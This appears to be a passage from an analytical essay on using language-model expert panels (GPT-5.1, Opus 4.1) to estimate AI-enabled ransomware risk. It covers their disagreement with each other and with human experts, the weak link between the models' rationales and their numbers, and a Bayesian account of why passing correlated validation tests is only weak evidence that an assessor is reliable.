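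Reading the explanations revealed the misunderstanding more clearly for GPT-5.1 than for Opus. GPT-5.1's written rationale included the calculation. Opus's rationales mentioned only things like "modest increases", and the $165,000 appeared only in its reasoning trace, the working text it produced before answering. A reviewer who saw only Opus's finished rationales could easily have missed the misunderstanding.

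The second round made the Opus panel worse. The only persona with the correct reading moved toward the majority, cutting its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after the mediator's summary showed it was an outlier. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the persona in the same position kept its estimate, on the grounds that the others had probably mixed up two quantities. Feedback in a Delphi study helps only if the panellists ask why someone disagrees.

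In a LessWrong discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, someone who builds these risk models says that experts, too, often interpret even very narrow questions differently. A close match between a model's estimates and a panel's may therefore show only that both interpreted an ambiguous question the same way.

### When the rationales don't explain the numbers

The two models' estimates differed most on how many groups would carry out ransomware attacks and how often. The table shows the median final estimates for an AI system that can solve the hardest benchmark task in the study.

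| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Product of the two | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Opus's figures imply about 19 times as many attacks as GPT-5.1's. Yet the two models gave much the same reasons why the numbers could not grow without limit, such as law enforcement and a crowded ransomware market. Those reasons didn't show why one model set the limit so much higher.

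Lorenz and Fritz had another model label 1,862 human and model rationales by the kinds of reasoning they contained. After accounting for the panel and the question, the labels explained only another 1.8% of the variation in how much the estimates rose. A reviewer therefore learns little about whether an estimate is right by checking that its rationale mentions all the right considerations.

Changing the personas also mattered much less than changing the model. Replacing the five security specialists with five identical superforecasters changed the malware estimates by an average of 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus. The two models' estimates must have differed by at least 7.8 points, since one was 5.0 points from Panel A and the other 12.8. Five personas of one model are therefore more like repeat runs of a single assessor than five experts.

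When assessors differ this much, a precise figure can mislead. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) mentions an alternative from Wisakanto and colleagues, who place risks in bands that span orders of magnitude. These bands would hide the difference between 27 and 30 criminal groups, which hardly matters, but still show the difference between 30 and 175.

### From a benchmark score to a real attack

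Estimating a missing benchmark score is much easier than estimating a criminal's chance of success. The panel has results from similar agents on the same tasks, and the tasks never change. Real defenders notice attacks and respond, but the risk models of Murray and colleagues leave out how defenders might adapt to AI. Those risk models also rest on poor data, because attackers publish very little and victims often don't disclose attacks. Good results on the three benchmarks are therefore evidence of how well the language models judge AI agents, but not criminals and their victims.

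Agreement with the experts doesn't fill this gap, because nobody has checked the experts' estimates either. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data link a benchmark score to a change in the risk factors, which is why they had to ask experts. If experts tend to be too impressed by difficult puzzles, a model trained on their writing may make the same mistake, and the mistake would look like a success in the comparison.

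Lorenz and Fritz accept most of this. They write that none of their tests is "definitive proof", and describe the gap between benchmarks and real outcomes as structural. But they argue that testing can still be useful without ground truth. An assessor that ignored evidence or misjudged easy proxy questions would have failed their tests, and the simple averages they used as baselines did worse than the models. They recommend using the method alongside experts, who would estimate the most important figures in a risk model while language models estimate the less critical ones.

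This is a reasonable defence of using the tests to reject bad assessors, but it gives less support to using the estimates of those that pass. In the ransomware case, both models had done well on the benchmarks, yet their estimates of the number of criminal groups differed by a factor of 6.5. At least one estimate must be far from the truth, and the benchmark scores don't show which.

### Combining the results

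A reader who knows how often reliable and unreliable assessors pass a test can work out what a pass is worth. The figures here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose that reliable assessors pass a test 95% of the time and unreliable ones 60%, and that the reader starts with even odds that an assessor is reliable. Then

*chance of being reliable after a pass* = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%

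*chance of being reliable after a failure* = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) ≈ 11%

Reliable assessors rarely fail, so a failure is strong evidence that an assessor is unreliable, but a pass is only weak evidence of reliability because most unreliable assessors pass too.

Passing several tests should be stronger evidence of reliability than passing one, but multiplying the pass rates assumes that the tests are independent. If they were, 0.95³ or 86% of reliable assessors would pass three tests, compared with 0.60³ or 22% of unreliable ones, and an assessor that passed all three would have an 80% chance of being reliable.

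But tests often share a weakness. Suppose half of the unreliable assessors know a trick that passes every test, and the other half pass each test 20% of the time. Unreliable assessors still pass any single test 60% of the time, so the first pass is worth exactly as much as before. The later ones add almost nothing:

| Tests passed | Chance of being reliable if tests are independent | If half the unreliable assessors know the trick |
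|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 2 | 71% | 63% |
| 3 | 80% | 63% |

The tests in this case have weaknesses of this kind. The accuracy test and the test with hidden names both used the agent descriptions, so a panel that relied on the hints would have done well on both. In the comparison with experts, the models and the humans started from the same 25% baseline and read the same task descriptions, which Murray and colleagues had drafted with the help of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An error in that material could have shifted all their estimates in the same direction.

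The 60% is the hardest figure to know, but an agency could estimate it by giving the tests to assessors it has reason to distrust. The crude rule would pass the comparison with Panel A. Lorenz and Fritz also tested Llama 4 Maverick, a weaker open model. Its Brier score on BountyBench was 0.159, almost as good as GPT-5.1's 0.156. Cybench separates them better, with scores of 0.170 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.146 for GPT-5.1.

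In their malware study, Murray and colleagues call for evaluation methods "whose weaknesses are independent". One candidate, also suggested by Lorenz and Fritz, is an exercise in which hired security testers attack a real network under controlled conditions. The panel would first estimate the testers' chance of success. Such a test would include defenders and would not depend on benchmark descriptions, though hired testers may behave differently from criminals. If the panel estimated a 70% chance and the testers succeeded in only two of 20 independent attempts, the agency would have a strong reason to distrust the panel's estimates for attacks of that kind, even if the panel had done well on the benchmarks.
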